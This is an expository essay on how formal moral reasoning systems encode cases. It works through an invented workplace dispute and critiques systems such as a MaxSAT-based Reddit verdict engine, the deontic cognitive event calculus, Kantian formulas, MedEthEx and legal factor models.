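# Power, prior history, consent, proportionality and epistemic authority in formal moral reasoning systems

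## How a formal system turns a moral case into a verdict

A formal moral reasoning system is a computer program that represents a case in symbols and uses stated rules or optimisation to derive a verdict on who, if anyone, acted wrongly. Part of the appeal is that anyone can trace how the program reached its verdict by reading the symbols, checking the rules and running it again. But the program can use only what someone has encoded, and some of what people weigh when they judge each other is hard to encode, including consent, a difference in power between two people, the history they share, and the proportion between an offence and the response to it. A program that relies on witnesses also needs some measure of how far to trust each of them, and a single number is the easiest measure to compute with.

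An invented case shows how much there is to write down. Dana sets Lee's shifts. She asks him to work a fifth unpaid Saturday, and he agrees, knowing that a colleague who refused lost shifts. That Saturday, Lee stays away without notice, and the business loses a $900 order. Dana then posts Lee's private messages to 30 staff. Most people will have views about both of them, and few will think that the two did the same thing.

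### What a predicate can hold

The basic unit of encoding is the predicate, a symbol that is true or false of one thing or of several things in relation. Logicians write the predicate first and the things it concerns in brackets, so Harmful(absence) means that Lee's absence was harmful. Harmful is a one-place predicate because it applies to one thing. A simple predicate applies to one person or act and includes no degree, time or relation.

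"Dana sets Lee's shifts" is written as a relation with two places, SetsShifts(Dana, Lee), and the order of the names matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relations* (2016) sorts two-place relations by whether they still hold when the two things swap positions. Marriage is symmetric because it holds both ways or not at all. "Taller than" is asymmetric because if it holds one way, it cannot hold the other. Love is neither, because the other person may or may not return it. Some relations need three or more places, as in Asks(Dana, Lee, Saturday).

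A relation can be expressed as a property of one individual. The encyclopedia's example is Antony's property of being married to Cleopatra, which belongs to him alone even though the marriage relates two people. An encoder could do the same here and record that Lee is a subordinate and Dana a manager. Both entries are true, but neither names the other person, so no rule can infer from them that Dana manages Lee rather than someone else.

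The system must also represent time, since this was Lee's fifth Saturday. The simplest way is to add a date inside the brackets, as in WorksUnpaid(Lee, week 1) and WorksUnpaid(Lee, week 2). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* (1999) calls this the method of temporal arguments. The philosopher Arthur Prior, who founded modern temporal logic in the 1950s, instead put an operator in front of the whole statement, such as P for "it was at some point the case that". P WorksUnpaid(Lee) is true whether Lee has worked one unpaid Saturday or four, so a program that has to count them needs either dates or a more elaborate formula. AI researchers also distinguish fluents, which are states that can change (Dana is in charge of the rota), from events, which change states (Dana posts the messages).

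"Harmful", like "tall" or "rich", also applies by degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* describes replacing true and false with a number from 0 (totally false) to 1 (totally true) and computing the value of a compound statement from the values of its parts. On one standard rule, "A and B" takes the smaller of the two values. If the absence is harmful to degree 0.4 and the posting to degree 0.8, then "both acts were harmful" is true to degree 0.4. The absence's 0.4 is a degree of harmfulness, not a 40 percent chance that it did harm. An encoder limited to yes or no will probably record yes for both acts, losing the difference between them.

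Some reasoning is defeasible, which means that the premise supports the conclusion without guaranteeing it. For example, Lee said yes, so normally he was committed to coming in. A defeater is a circumstance, such as fraud or duress, that cancels what would otherwise follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* traces the idea in law to H. L. A. Hart, who pointed out in 1949 that a claim to have a contract can fail even when the facts meet the standard definition of one. The epistemologist John Pollock later distinguished two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite conclusion, such as a message from Lee on Friday withdrawing his yes. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the premise supports the conclusion in this case. What happened to the colleague looks like an undercutting defeater, because Lee's yes, given with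 that threat in the background, may not show what a yes usually does.

Ordinary deductive logic cannot handle this directly because it is monotonic, meaning that adding premises never removes a conclusion. In a nonmonotonic logic, a new fact can remove one.

### Encoding, inference, verdict

A formal moral reasoning system turns a description of a case into a verdict in three steps. First, in encoding, a person or a language model (the encoder) reads the description and fills in the predicates and any scores. Then, in inference, a program works out what follows from those entries, or which combination of true and false values fits them best. Finally, a rule turns the result into a verdict.

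*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) uses the first two steps as a filter. The three Google DeepMind researchers wanted moral dilemmas that leave no room for compromise, to train a language model. A larger model read four classic works of literature and wrote true-or-false formulas for each candidate dilemma's premise, P, and its two conflicting duties, D1 and D2. The researchers passed these formulas to Z3, a Microsoft program that checks whether a set of statements can all be true at once. A dilemma counted as real if P could be true with each duty separately but not with both together. Suppose the premise is that a man cannot be both at a trial and at a sickbed, while one duty requires him to be at the trial and the other at the sickbed. He can fulfil either duty but not both, so the dilemma passes. Of the 185 candidates, 156 passed.

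Z3 gives an exact answer about the formulas, but it has no access to the novel. If the novel mentions a friend who could have sat at the sickbed, and the encoder left that friend out of P, the check will confirm a conflict that the novel does not contain.

### A forum that judges two people at once

*Are You the A-hole?* (Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes all three steps and finishes with a verdict on a person. The system, presented at the Canadian Conference on Artificial Intelligence in May 2026, uses cases from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict from their own lives and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* (Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues, 2025) drew 369,161 posts and 11 million comments from the same forum.

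Commenters give a reason and, by convention, one of four labels. The labels look like grades for the poster, but they carry more than that. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* is one work that has had to spell them out, as instructions for language models acting as judges, and *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) defines them this way:

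- YTA ("you're the asshole"): the poster is at fault.
- NTA ("not the asshole"): the poster is not to blame and the other party is.
- ESH ("everyone sucks here"): both are to blame.
- NAH ("no assholes here"): neither is to blame.

A fifth label, INFO, means that details are missing. Three of the four main labels include an explicit judgment of the other party, who usually has not told their side.

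After 18 hours, a bot sets the official verdict to the label of the comment with the most votes. Most verdicts favor the poster. According to the statistics page *amitheasshole flairs*, 72 percent of the bot's verdicts between November 2022 and April 2023 were NTA, 16 percent were YTA, 5 percent were NAH and 4 percent were ESH. Munir and colleagues object that the procedure rewards popularity, so a well-argued comment has no effect on the verdict if it arrives late or goes against the mood of the thread. Their system uses the reasons in all the top-level comments (direct replies to the post), and its verdict differs from the forum's in 62 percent of the 600 disputed cases they ran.

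### Four predicates and a weighted vote

The encoder is GPT-5.1, a language model from OpenAI. For each comment it fills in four predicates about the poster, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- harm: the poster did harm;
- intent: the poster did it intentionally;
- empathy: the poster showed empathy;
- apology: the poster apologised.

Munir and colleagues took harm and intent from dyadic morality, a psychological theory that people judge an act wrong when they see one party harming another. They took empathy from moral foundations theory, and apology from work on how people repair a damaged reputation. Dyadic morality is about two parties, so it is a little odd that the predicates taken from it have only one place and that the harm entry does not record who suffered the harm.

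GPT-5.1 also scores the quality of each comment's reasoning, and the system uses those scores to decide how much weight the comment gets. The form has no option for "not mentioned", so a comment that never mentions an apology still gets a 0 or a 1 for it. A 0 then counts at full weight as evidence that the poster did not apologise.

The comments disagree, so no single assignment of true and false will agree with all of them. Munir and colleagues therefore treat every entry as a soft constraint, a weighted statement that the solver may reject. Z3 has a mode for MaxSAT (maximum satisfiability), the task of finding the assignment that minimises the total weight of rejected soft constraints. Suppose three people comment on Lee's absence. One, with weight 40, thinks that Lee did harm; the other two, with weights 24 and 12, think that he did not. Setting harm to true means rejecting the two denials,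 with a total weight of 24 + 12 = 36, while setting it to false means rejecting the one affirmation, with a weight of 40. The solver therefore sets harm to true, even though most of the commenters disagree.

Nothing in this example required a solver. MaxSAT becomes hard, and useful, when statements constrain one another. A designer could add a hard constraint, meaning one that the solver may never reject, to the effect that nobody can apologise for a harm that did not happen. Z3 would then have to trade the evidence on apology against the evidence on harm. But Munir and colleagues add no hard constraints, and every soft constraint concerns one predicate only. The total cost is therefore the sum of four separate costs,

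cost = cost(harm) + cost(intent) + cost(empathy) + cost(apology),

and the cheapest assignment overall is the one that picks the cheaper value of each predicate on its own. In effect the system holds four weighted votes. That may still be a better procedure than counting upvotes, but the logical consistency that the paper claims for its verdicts does not come from the solver reconciling one predicate with another.

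The paper illustrates the method with one expert of weight 50 who disagrees with ten trolls of weight 5 each, and concludes that the solver will favor the expert. But the trolls' combined weight is also 50, so this is a tie. The expert would win against nine trolls and lose to eleven.

### The decision table

Once the four votes are in, a fixed table gives the verdict.

| Harm | Intent | Empathy | Apology | Verdict | Rule |
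| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no | any | any | any | NTA | Vindication: no unjustified harm, so no grievance |
| yes | yes | any | any | YTA | Malice: an apology cannot undo intentional harm |
| yes | no | yes | any | NAH | Tragedy: accidental harm, repaired by empathy |
| yes | no | no | yes | NAH | Tragedy: accidental harm, repaired by apology |
| yes | no | no | no | ESH | Negligence: accidental harm, with no repair |

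Munir and colleagues base the second row on the criminal-law idea of *mens rea*, the guilty mind, and the last three on restorative justice, in which it matters whether an offender has tried to mend the relationship. Four yes-or-no predicates allow sixteen combinations. Harm and intent alone determine the verdict in twelve of them, the eight without harm and the four with intentional harm. Empathy and apology affect the verdict only in the remaining four, where the harm was accidental.

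The verdicts on the right use the forum's labels but with different meanings. On the forum, ESH ("everyone sucks here") faults both parties. In the table, a careless poster who fails to make amends gets ESH whatever the other person did. NAH likewise clears the other party without any evidence about them. The table also never returns ESH when the poster did harm on purpose. If two people set out to hurt each other, it returns YTA for whichever of them wrote the post, although this should be the clearest case of ESH.

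This is because, as Munir and colleagues acknowledge, their system is monadic. It computes the verdict from the poster's predicates alone, with negligence as a stand-in for shared blame. They propose that a later version extract a second set of predicates for the other party and compare the two sets, which would move it from "judging individuals to judging interactions". *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), which scores the advice that language models give on similar posts, also focuses on the person who asked, and it puts "both are to blame" in the same category as "neither is".

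A second set of predicates would let the system return ESH for the right reason, but would not be enough to represent an interaction. With one set of simple predicates for Dana and another for Lee, the system could record that each did harm on purpose, but not that Dana sets Lee's shifts.

### What the scheme leaves out

In their limitations section, Munir and colleagues state that their predicates prioritize tractability over social nuance. They say the scheme omits power asymmetry, prior history, consent and proportionality, and reduces epistemic authority to a single number.

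Most of these need more than a simple predicate. Power asymmetry means that one party can affect the other's interests or options far more than the reverse, so it needs a relation with at least two places and probably a degree. Prior history needs dates or some other record of the order and number of events. One person gives consent to another for a particular act, and a defeater such as duress can cancel it. Proportionality requires a harm or burden to fit what someone offers to justify it, which means comparing two quantities.

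Epistemic authority is the standing that gives a person's testimony or judgement a claim to be believed on some question. "On some question" is the part that a scalar, a single number, has trouble with, because the same commenter may know a great deal about shift work and nothing about Lee. (Strictly, the system gives each comment two numbers, one for harm and intent and another for empathy and apology. Each of them still stands for everything that might make the commenter worth believing on those matters.)

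The catalogue that Yudkin and colleagues compiled suggests that the omissions affect ordinary cases on this forum as well as exotic ones. Human coders and then a machine-learning model sorted the posts into 29 types of dilemma, and a post could belong to more than one type. In 44.2 percent of posts, someone may have done something that the other person in a relationship disapproved of. In 24.0 percent, someone may have failed to do what the other person wanted or expected. Possible overreaction, which is a question of proportionality, appeared in 35.7 percent, and broken promises appeared in 9.0 percent. These figures cover only what the posts are about, so they do not show how often the verdict would change if a system could represent the relationship or the size of the response.

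### Lee and Dana in the table

Suppose Lee asks the forum whether he was wrong to stay away. The business lost a $900 order, so harm is 1. Intent is harder to encode because Lee stayed away on purpose but may not have wanted the order to fall through, and one yes-or-no entry cannot record both. An encoder who treats the deliberate absence as the intentional act writes 1. Lee showed no empathy and did not apologize, but this does not change the verdict when harm and intent are both 1. Under the table's rule for malice, the verdict is YTA.

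Now Dana posts the messages and asks about them. Thirty people have read what Lee wrote in private, so harm is 1. Dana posted the messages deliberately, so intent is 1.

| Act | Harm | Intent | Empathy | Apology | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lee stays away without notice | yes | yes | no | no | YTA |
| Dana posts Lee's private messages | yes | yes | no | no | YTA |

The rows are identical, so from this point on the program cannot distinguish the two acts. The verdict that both people acted wrongly may well be correct, but it can stay the same even when power, history, consent and proportion change. Suppose Lee had guaranteed hours and had volunteered for the shift, which was his first Saturday and paid double. His absence would still be deliberate and still lose the order, so his row would not change. If Dana were a colleague with no say over the rota and showed the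 messages to one friend instead of 30 staff, her row would also stay the same, provided that still counted as harm.

Consent and power can affect the verdict only through the encoder's reading of a comment. The first row of the table refers to *unjustified* harm, and Munir and colleagues explain that a poster who acted within their rights should be found innocent. An encoder who applied that reading might decide that Lee owed nobody a fifth unpaid Saturday, especially after a yes given under threat, and record harm as 0. Lee would then get NTA. Consent and power would have decided that verdict, but before the solver ran. The solver would receive only a 0, which an encoder would also record if the order had never been lost.

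## The view that a more expressive logic is enough

A defender of formal methods can accept everything in the Lee and Dana example and blame the form the encoder had to fill in. Logicians have notation for relations, time, belief, intention and obligation. On this view, Munir and colleagues lost power, history and consent because they chose a very small language, and a designer who chooses a larger one can restore them.

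### From "harm" to a formula with people and times in it

The deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC) is one such language. "Deontic" concerns obligation, "cognitive" concerns states of mind, and the event calculus is an older system for reasoning about what events change. In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) used DCEC to program a principle about acts that have both good and bad effects. In *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019) list virtue ethics and *akrasia* (giving in to temptation against one's own principles) among its other uses.

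Take the entry harm = 1 for Lee's absence. In DCEC, an encoder would replace it with several statements. The first records who did what and when, and the second records what changed as a result:

happens(action(Lee, stayAway), Sat5)

initiates(action(Lee, stayAway), orderLost, Sat5)

Next come the modal operators, which apply to whole statements. K stands for knowledge, B for belief, D for desire and I for intention, and each takes a person, a time and a formula. With ¬ for "not", the encoder can write:

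I(Lee, Sat5, happens(action(Lee, stayAway), Sat5))

¬I(Lee, Sat5, Holds(orderLost, Sat5))

Lee meant to stay away but did not mean to lose the order, and these facts now have separate entries. The operators can also be nested, so B(Dana, t, K(Lee, t, φ)) means that Dana believes that Lee knows φ. If φ describes what happened to the colleague who refused, that belief is much of the difference between a request and an implied threat.

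The obligation operator, O, takes a condition as well as an act, because a plain "ought" leads to contradictions in standard deontic logic. These contradictions usually come from duties that apply only once someone has broken another duty. For example, Lee ought to come in, but if he is not coming in, he ought to warn Dana.

Earlier programs for the same doctrine used simpler logics, which Govindarajulu and Bringsjord consider too weak. Propositional logic treats each statement as a single unit. It can have a symbol for "the colleague refused and lost shifts", but it cannot state the general rule that anyone who refuses loses shifts. First-order logic can state the rule, but it is extensional, which means that a program may replace a name with any other name for the same thing.

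Replacing one term with another that refers to the same thing can produce false conclusions about what someone knows. In Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's example, an agent knows that the killer is the owner of the knife. Moe owns the knife, but the agent does not know that Moe is the killer. If "knows" is an ordinary predicate, the program replaces "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" and concludes that the agent does know it, which is a contradiction. The same mistake could count against Lee, who knew that he was skipping his fifth Saturday. The $900 order fell on that Saturday, so an extensional program would conclude that he knew he was skipping the day of the order. DCEC's prover avoids this by turning each statement about a state of mind into a single symbol before passing the problem to a first-order prover, which then cannot replace terms inside the statement.

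DCEC's expressiveness means that a program using it may run forever on some questions, because no procedure can settle, for every first-order formula, whether it follows from a given set of premises. The two trolley problems that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord simulated needed only 39 and 38 formulas and took about a second each. Their version also can't handle uncertainty, which would be a serious gap on a forum where commenters disagree about the facts.

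### Lee and Dana with the relations put back

Here is the case in DCEC's notation. The symbol ∧ means "and", and S(a, b, t, φ) means that a tells b at time t that φ. The times t1 to t4 run in order, and the fifth Saturday falls between t3 and t4.

| What happened | Formula |
| --- | --- |
| Dana sets Lee's shifts | Holds(setsShifts(Dana, Lee), t) for every t from Sat1 to Sat5 |
| Lee works four unpaid Saturdays | happens(action(Lee, workUnpaid), Sat1), and likewise for Sat2, Sat3 and Sat4 |
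| A colleague refuses, then loses shifts | happens(action(Colleague, refuse), t1) ∧ Holds(lostShifts(Colleague), t2) |
| Lee knows this when Dana asks him | K(Lee, t3, the formula in the row above) |
| Lee says that he will come | S(Lee, Dana, t3, happens(action(Lee, workUnpaid), Sat5)) |
| Lee stays away | happens(action(Lee, stayAway), Sat5) |
| Dana posts the messages to 30 staff | happens(action(Dana, post(messages(Lee), 30)), t4) |

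A program can now distinguish Lee's absence from Dana's posting, and this case from the milder variants. If Dana had no say over the rota, the first row would be removed. If this had been Lee's first Saturday, the second row would be removed. If Dana had shown the messages to only one friend, the 30 would change to 1.

A designer can now write a rule that uses these differences: if x sets y's shifts, and y knows when saying yes that someone who refused has lost shifts, then the yes does not bind y. DCEC's inference is nonmonotonic, so the rule could work as a defeater, removing a duty that the program would otherwise infer from Lee's yes. (Logics of normative power go further and treat the yes as an act that changes what Lee owes.) But the notation only lets the designer state the rule, and someone still has to decide that control over shifts matters morally and that one colleague's experience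 is enough to make a threat.

A system can also have a more expressive logic and not use what it adds. The situation calculus, another system for reasoning about actions, represents each situation together with the whole sequence of actions that led to it, so it includes history. *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics* (Limarga, Song and colleagues, 2024) uses it to write out five ethical principles, including utilitarianism and "no new harm". All five judge a plan by which statements are true at the end, in some cases compared with the start. Two plans with the same start and end therefore get the same verdict, whatever happened in between. The system also classifies things only as harmful or not harmful, and the paper leaves degrees of harm to future work.

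### Where the rules should come from

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, argue that the rules should not come from what people think. Their main reason is the is-ought gap, which means that premises about how people behave or judge do not by themselves support a conclusion about how anyone ought to behave. Training only on unbiased people does not solve the problem, because people are often unaware of their biases, and experiments have found that even professional ethicists' intuitions are vulnerable to bias. A designer would also need some principle for deciding which judgments are good enough to train on, so learning the principles from the judgments would be circular.

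Hooker and Kim had already made a related complaint in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (2018), about a system that Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson trained on ethicists' intuitions. The system scores how far each option satisfies or violates duties such as respect for autonomy. Hooker and Kim imagine a company that gives false testimony to send an innocent manager to prison, which pleases 10,000 shareholders. If each shareholder's benefit counts as 1, the violation of the manager's autonomy has to count as −10,001 for the system to reject the plan. With one shareholder, −2 would be enough. Hooker and Kim see no reason why the value of the manager's autonomy should depend on how many people stand to gain from violating it.

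Their alternative starts from the idea that people act for reasons, so that every action has the form "if these conditions hold, do this". They write such an action plan as C(a) ⇒ A(a), meaning that agent a takes the conditions C to justify the act A. The plan has to pass several tests, and the best known is the generalization principle, which descends from Kant:

◇P( ∀x (C(x) ⇒ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) )

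Here ∀x means "for everyone", P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ means "agent a can rationally believe that". The formula requires that a can rationally believe it is physically possible that everyone adopts the plan and a's reasons still hold when a acts on them. Suppose someone plans to steal a watch because he wants one and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole, shops would lock up their watches and he could no longer get away with it, so the plan fails this requirement.

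Kim and colleagues call the filled-in formula a test proposition. Ethical theory determines which proposition has to be true, and observation, such as asking shop owners what they would do if theft became common, determines whether it is true. What people think can therefore count as evidence about the facts without setting the moral standard. Munir and colleagues' single entry for unjustified harm does not separate the facts from the standard.

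A second test, respect for autonomy, requires roughly that a's plan not conflict with an ethical plan of b's unless b has given informed consent. Kim and colleagues treat consent as one of the conditions in b's own plan. Suppose Lee plans to keep his messages private unless he has agreed to share them. Dana's posting conflicts with that plan. If Lee had agreed, the condition in his plan would not be met, so there would be no conflict.

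The third test requires the plan to produce at least as much utility as any available alternative that passes the other two. Kim and colleagues do not defend the three principles at length. They borrow logical notation without building a deductive system, so their work is a proposal for how to state principles, not a working program.

The result also depends on how someone describes the agent's reasons. Hooker and Kim discuss an ambulance driver who uses the siren to get to a meeting with his boss. The plan "use the siren when I am late for my boss and traffic is heavy" passes the generalization test, because those circumstances are rare. "Use the siren whenever it is important to be on time" fails, because the city would crack down. Hooker and Kim require the most general description that still fits the driver's reasoning, which seems right, but the formula cannot supply that description.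 An encoder would face the same problem when deciding whether Lee stayed away because he had agreed under threat or because he did not feel like working.

### A whole theory, checked by machine

The best evidence that formal languages can hold serious moral philosophy comes from Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*. They took the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument for a supreme moral principle and checked it in Isabelle/HOL, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows. In outline, Gewirth's argument runs:

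1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. So I regard that purpose as good.
3. Whatever my purpose, I need freedom and well-being to pursue it.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
5. So I have a claim right to them.
6. The same goes for every agent, so every agent has this right.

Encoding this takes a lot of machinery. "I" refers to a different person in each mouth, so Fuenmayor and Benzmüller used the philosopher David Kaplan's logic for such words. They combined it with a logic of conditional obligation and with higher-order logic, which can make general statements about purposes and properties as well as people. A right comes out as a relation between its holder and everyone else:

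RightTo(a, φ) = O(∀b ¬InterferesWith(b, φ(a)))

In words, a has a right to φ if it ought to be the case that nobody interferes with a's having φ. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller think earlier systems, including Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's, could not represent a theory like this without simplifying it considerably.

Formalising Gewirth's theory showed that the proof works, but only with premises he had not stated. One of them strengthens Kant's "ought implies can" to say that if something ought to be so, then it also ought to be possible. A separate tool confirmed that the axioms are consistent, and a standard laptop verifies the whole proof in under a second.

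Isabelle guarantees that the conclusion follows from the axioms, but the axioms can still describe the world poorly. Under one of them, someone interferes with a state of affairs exactly when that state is impossible. Lee could have refused the fifth Saturday and lost shifts for it. Because refusing was possible, the axiom implies that nobody interfered with it, despite Dana's threat. If illness had made it impossible for Lee to come in, the axiom would imply that somebody had interfered. A designer could write a better axiom, but the proof checker would not require one.

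### Deciding whether the terms apply

The main objection to the whole approach is that a richer formula has more terms, and someone has to decide whether each of them applies. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord accept that their method needs access to an agent's intentions at all times. In their trolley simulations, they supplied by hand the duty to save the two people on the track and the value of a death.

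A system from October 2026 gives some idea of how well a language model can make these decisions. Boven, Behnke and Graus (2026), in *Machina Pauliana*, automated the *actio pauliana*, a rule in Dutch bankruptcy law that lets an insolvency practitioner undo certain transactions that left creditors worse off. In a typical case, a director sells himself the company car months before the bankruptcy and offsets the price against a loan he says he made to the company. The rule requires that the transaction was voluntary and harmed the creditors, and that the debtor knew or should have known it would. If the other party gave something in return, the rule requires that they also knew or should have known this.

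The researchers wrote the rule by hand in Catala, a programming language for law, with help from an insolvency practitioner and a legal scholar. They left the contestable terms as yes-or-no inputs. A language model fills these in from the facts of the case, with or without similar past judgments to consult, and the Catala program derives the result.

They tested three models on ten judgments they had annotated by hand. The F1 score combines the share of a model's yes answers that are correct with the share of true yeses it finds, and a perfect score is 1. The models scored between 0.72 and 0.77 on the criteria and final verdict together. They got the verdict itself right in six or seven of the ten cases, and coin flips would be right in seven or more about 17 percent of the time. Most of the cases came from a journal that publishes legally interesting ones, so they were probably harder than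 average.

Scores varied far more between criteria than between models. F1 was 0.82 to 0.89 for whether the transaction was voluntary and 0.75 to 0.86 for harm to creditors, but only 0.10 to 0.25 for knowledge, which DCEC's K operator makes easy to write down. A stronger model might not fix this either. In one case, all three models found the debtor's knowledge unproven, while the court treated it as established because nobody had sufficiently disputed it. This was hard to infer from the facts the models received.

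The choice of terms can also go wrong. In *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) had language models turn European data protection law into rules. In one case, an outside health provider lawfully examined a manufacturer's workers, and the manufacturer's HR department wanted the detailed results, including anxiety scores. The models encoded the whole health programme as one unit, so the provider's medical exemption also covered the employer, and the rules wrongly classed the HR use as lawful. The rules had no logical errors, and other models had already checked them. A relation recording who processes the data, and for what purpose, would have prevented the mistake. This supports the case for richer formulas, although the language already allowed such a relation and the encoder left it out.

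Translating individual sentences is less of a problem. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025) found that chat models translate well into first-order logic, and *PolicyKG* (2026) describes a pipeline that produced formulas for 351 of 443 institutional rules. Roles are harder to translate. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports good results overall but recommends that people check any formula in which it matters who does what, as it always does for power asymmetry.

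Defenders can reply that someone has to make these judgements under any method, and that a formula at least shows where they are. The Dutch system gives them some support. In one case, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 cited the same precedent but reached opposite conclusions about whether a payment had harmed creditors. Gemini classified it as taking money out of their reach, while GPT-5.5, like the court, classified it as correcting a bank's mistake. A lawyer can check that entry without reopening the rest of the case. In another case, a model's explanation placed a 2005 transaction within a year of a 2009 bankruptcy, and the Catala program compared the dates and rejected the claim.

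Names help a reviewer in the same way. People who checked GPT-5.1's entries for Munir and colleagues found errors about what to attribute to the poster in 7 percent of the comments. A reviewer could spot such a mix-up in an entry that names who harmed whom, but not in one that reads harm = 1.

So the reply seems right about any judgement that has its own entry, but it does not help with whatever the encoder left out. A reviewer who reads K(Lee, t3, …) can ask whether Lee really knew what had happened to his colleague. If the encoder never mentioned the colleague, the reviewer sees only that Lee said yes.

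## The view that moral factors need weights, not truth values

Even if the encoder's record of Lee and Dana is complete and correct, two people can accept all of it and still disagree about who was wrong, because one thinks a promise made under pressure counts for a lot and the other thinks it counts for very little. *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?* (2026) gives a simpler case. A community organisation has promised to run a workshop for four people but could instead run a different one for seven. Nobody disputes the promise or the numbers, only how much the promise counts against three extra people.

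People who start from this disagreement treat a moral factor as a reason with a certain strength, and a verdict as the result of comparing strengths. Munir and colleagues' system also has weights, but these measure how much to trust each comment. Once the solver sets harm to 1, the system treats a ruined afternoon the same as a ruined career.

### Ross's duties and the Andersons' programs

The philosopher W. D. Ross argued in 1930 that people have prima facie duties, each of which holds unless a stronger one overrides it. He listed seven: fidelity (keeping promises), reparation (making up for past wrongs), gratitude, justice, beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (not doing harm) and self-improvement.

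An overridden duty still counts for something, unlike a defeated one. If Dana had released Lee from his promise, Lee would no longer have had a duty to keep it. But if someone breaks a dinner promise to save a drowning child, the duty to keep the promise is only overridden. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) point out in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* that the promise can explain why the rescuer feels a need to apologise to the friend. A program that only adds and removes conclusions has no obvious way to represent an overridden reason.

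Ross left it to intuition which duty is stronger in a given case. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, object that this lets people rationalise whatever they feel like doing. They wanted a program to learn the answer from cases on which ethicists agree. Their program, MedEthEx, handles only dilemmas in which a competent adult patient refuses a treatment and a healthcare worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. An ethicist scores both options on each of three duties, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for maximal satisfaction, and the program, trained on four cases, uses the difference between the two scores for each duty.

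| The patient refuses | Nonmaleficence, in favor of trying again | Beneficence, in favor of trying again | Autonomy, in favor of accepting | Ethicists' answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a life-saving antibiotic, on long-held religious grounds | 4 | 4 | 3 | accept |
| a drug for minor symptoms, because of a false rumor | 0 | 2 | 2 | accept |
| chemotherapy, convinced that he has no cancer | 2 | 2 | 2 | try again |
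| simple surgery on a facial growth, apparently out of depression | 0 | 4 | 2 | try again |

Giving each duty a fixed weight per point (n, b and a) and comparing the totals cannot produce the right answer in both cases unless respect for autonomy counts against an option. The antibiotic case requires 3a > 4(n + b), and the chemotherapy case requires n + b > a. Together they give 3a > 4a, which is possible only if a is negative. Anderson and colleagues concluded that linear weights are not expressive enough and turned to inductive logic programming, which searches for rules that cover all the right answers and none of the wrong ones. From four of the 18 possible cases, the program learned a rule to try again when the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or forfeit a large benefit.

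This is less damaging to weights than it looks. The weighted sum fails because the scale gives a fully autonomous refusal 3 points and a partly autonomous one 2, as if the two were nearly the same. Suppose they count 13 and 3 instead, with n = 2 and b = 1. The antibiotic case then comes out at 13 to 12 for accepting and the chemotherapy case at 6 to 3 for trying again, and these numbers reproduce the learned rule in all 18 cases. So the example rules out an evenly spaced scale, not weights as such. (The 13 is admittedly a rule in disguise, since the other two duties can never add up to more than 12.)

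Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, extended the approach to any field in which ethicists agree on enough cases. Their most useful addition is that the program reports a contradiction when ethicists give opposite answers to two cases with the same scores. Someone then has to add a feature or widen a scale. In a set of cases about when a car should take control from its driver, the ethicist had to widen the scale for preventing harm from ±1 to ±2. Lee and Dana had identical rows in Munir and colleagues' table, so if ethicists excused one and condemned the other, GenEth would at least show that the form was missing something.

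Anderson and Anderson tested the learned principles on 28 questions. Five ethicists answered each question, and 123 of their 140 answers (88 percent) matched the program's. But 60 percent of the questions were training cases, and one of the ethicists worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. Without that ethicist, 95 of 112 answers (85 percent) matched.

### Factors and dimensions in law

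Researchers in AI and law have worked on similar problems for longer, mostly using disputes over trade secrets. *Towards Supporting Legal Argumentation with NLP* (2024) traces the development from HYPO, Kevin Ashley's 1991 system, to CATO, a tutoring system that Vincent Aleven built on HYPO in 1997. HYPO used dimensions, which are aspects of a case with a range of values that increasingly favor one side. For example, the more outsiders a company disclosed its secret to, the stronger the defendant's position. CATO used factors, which are either present or absent. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026) defines factors as defeasible, stereotypical fact patterns that favor one side.

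In practice the two were closer than this suggests. According to *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (2022), 10 of HYPO's 13 dimensions were already yes-or-no. Disclosure was a real range, so replacing it took two factors, one for ordinary disclosures to outsiders and a stronger one for information in the public domain.

The philosopher John Horty gave two exact accounts of how past decisions bind later ones. Under his result model, a precedent binds only when the new case is at least as strong for the side that won, meaning that it contains all the winner's factors from the precedent and no factors for the loser that the precedent lacked. His reason model also uses the court's reason, so it represents a precedent as a triple (s, X, x), where s is the set of factors present, X is the set of the winner's factors that the court relied on, and x is the outcome. The decision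 ranks X above all the loser's factors in s taken together, and later courts may not contradict that ranking.

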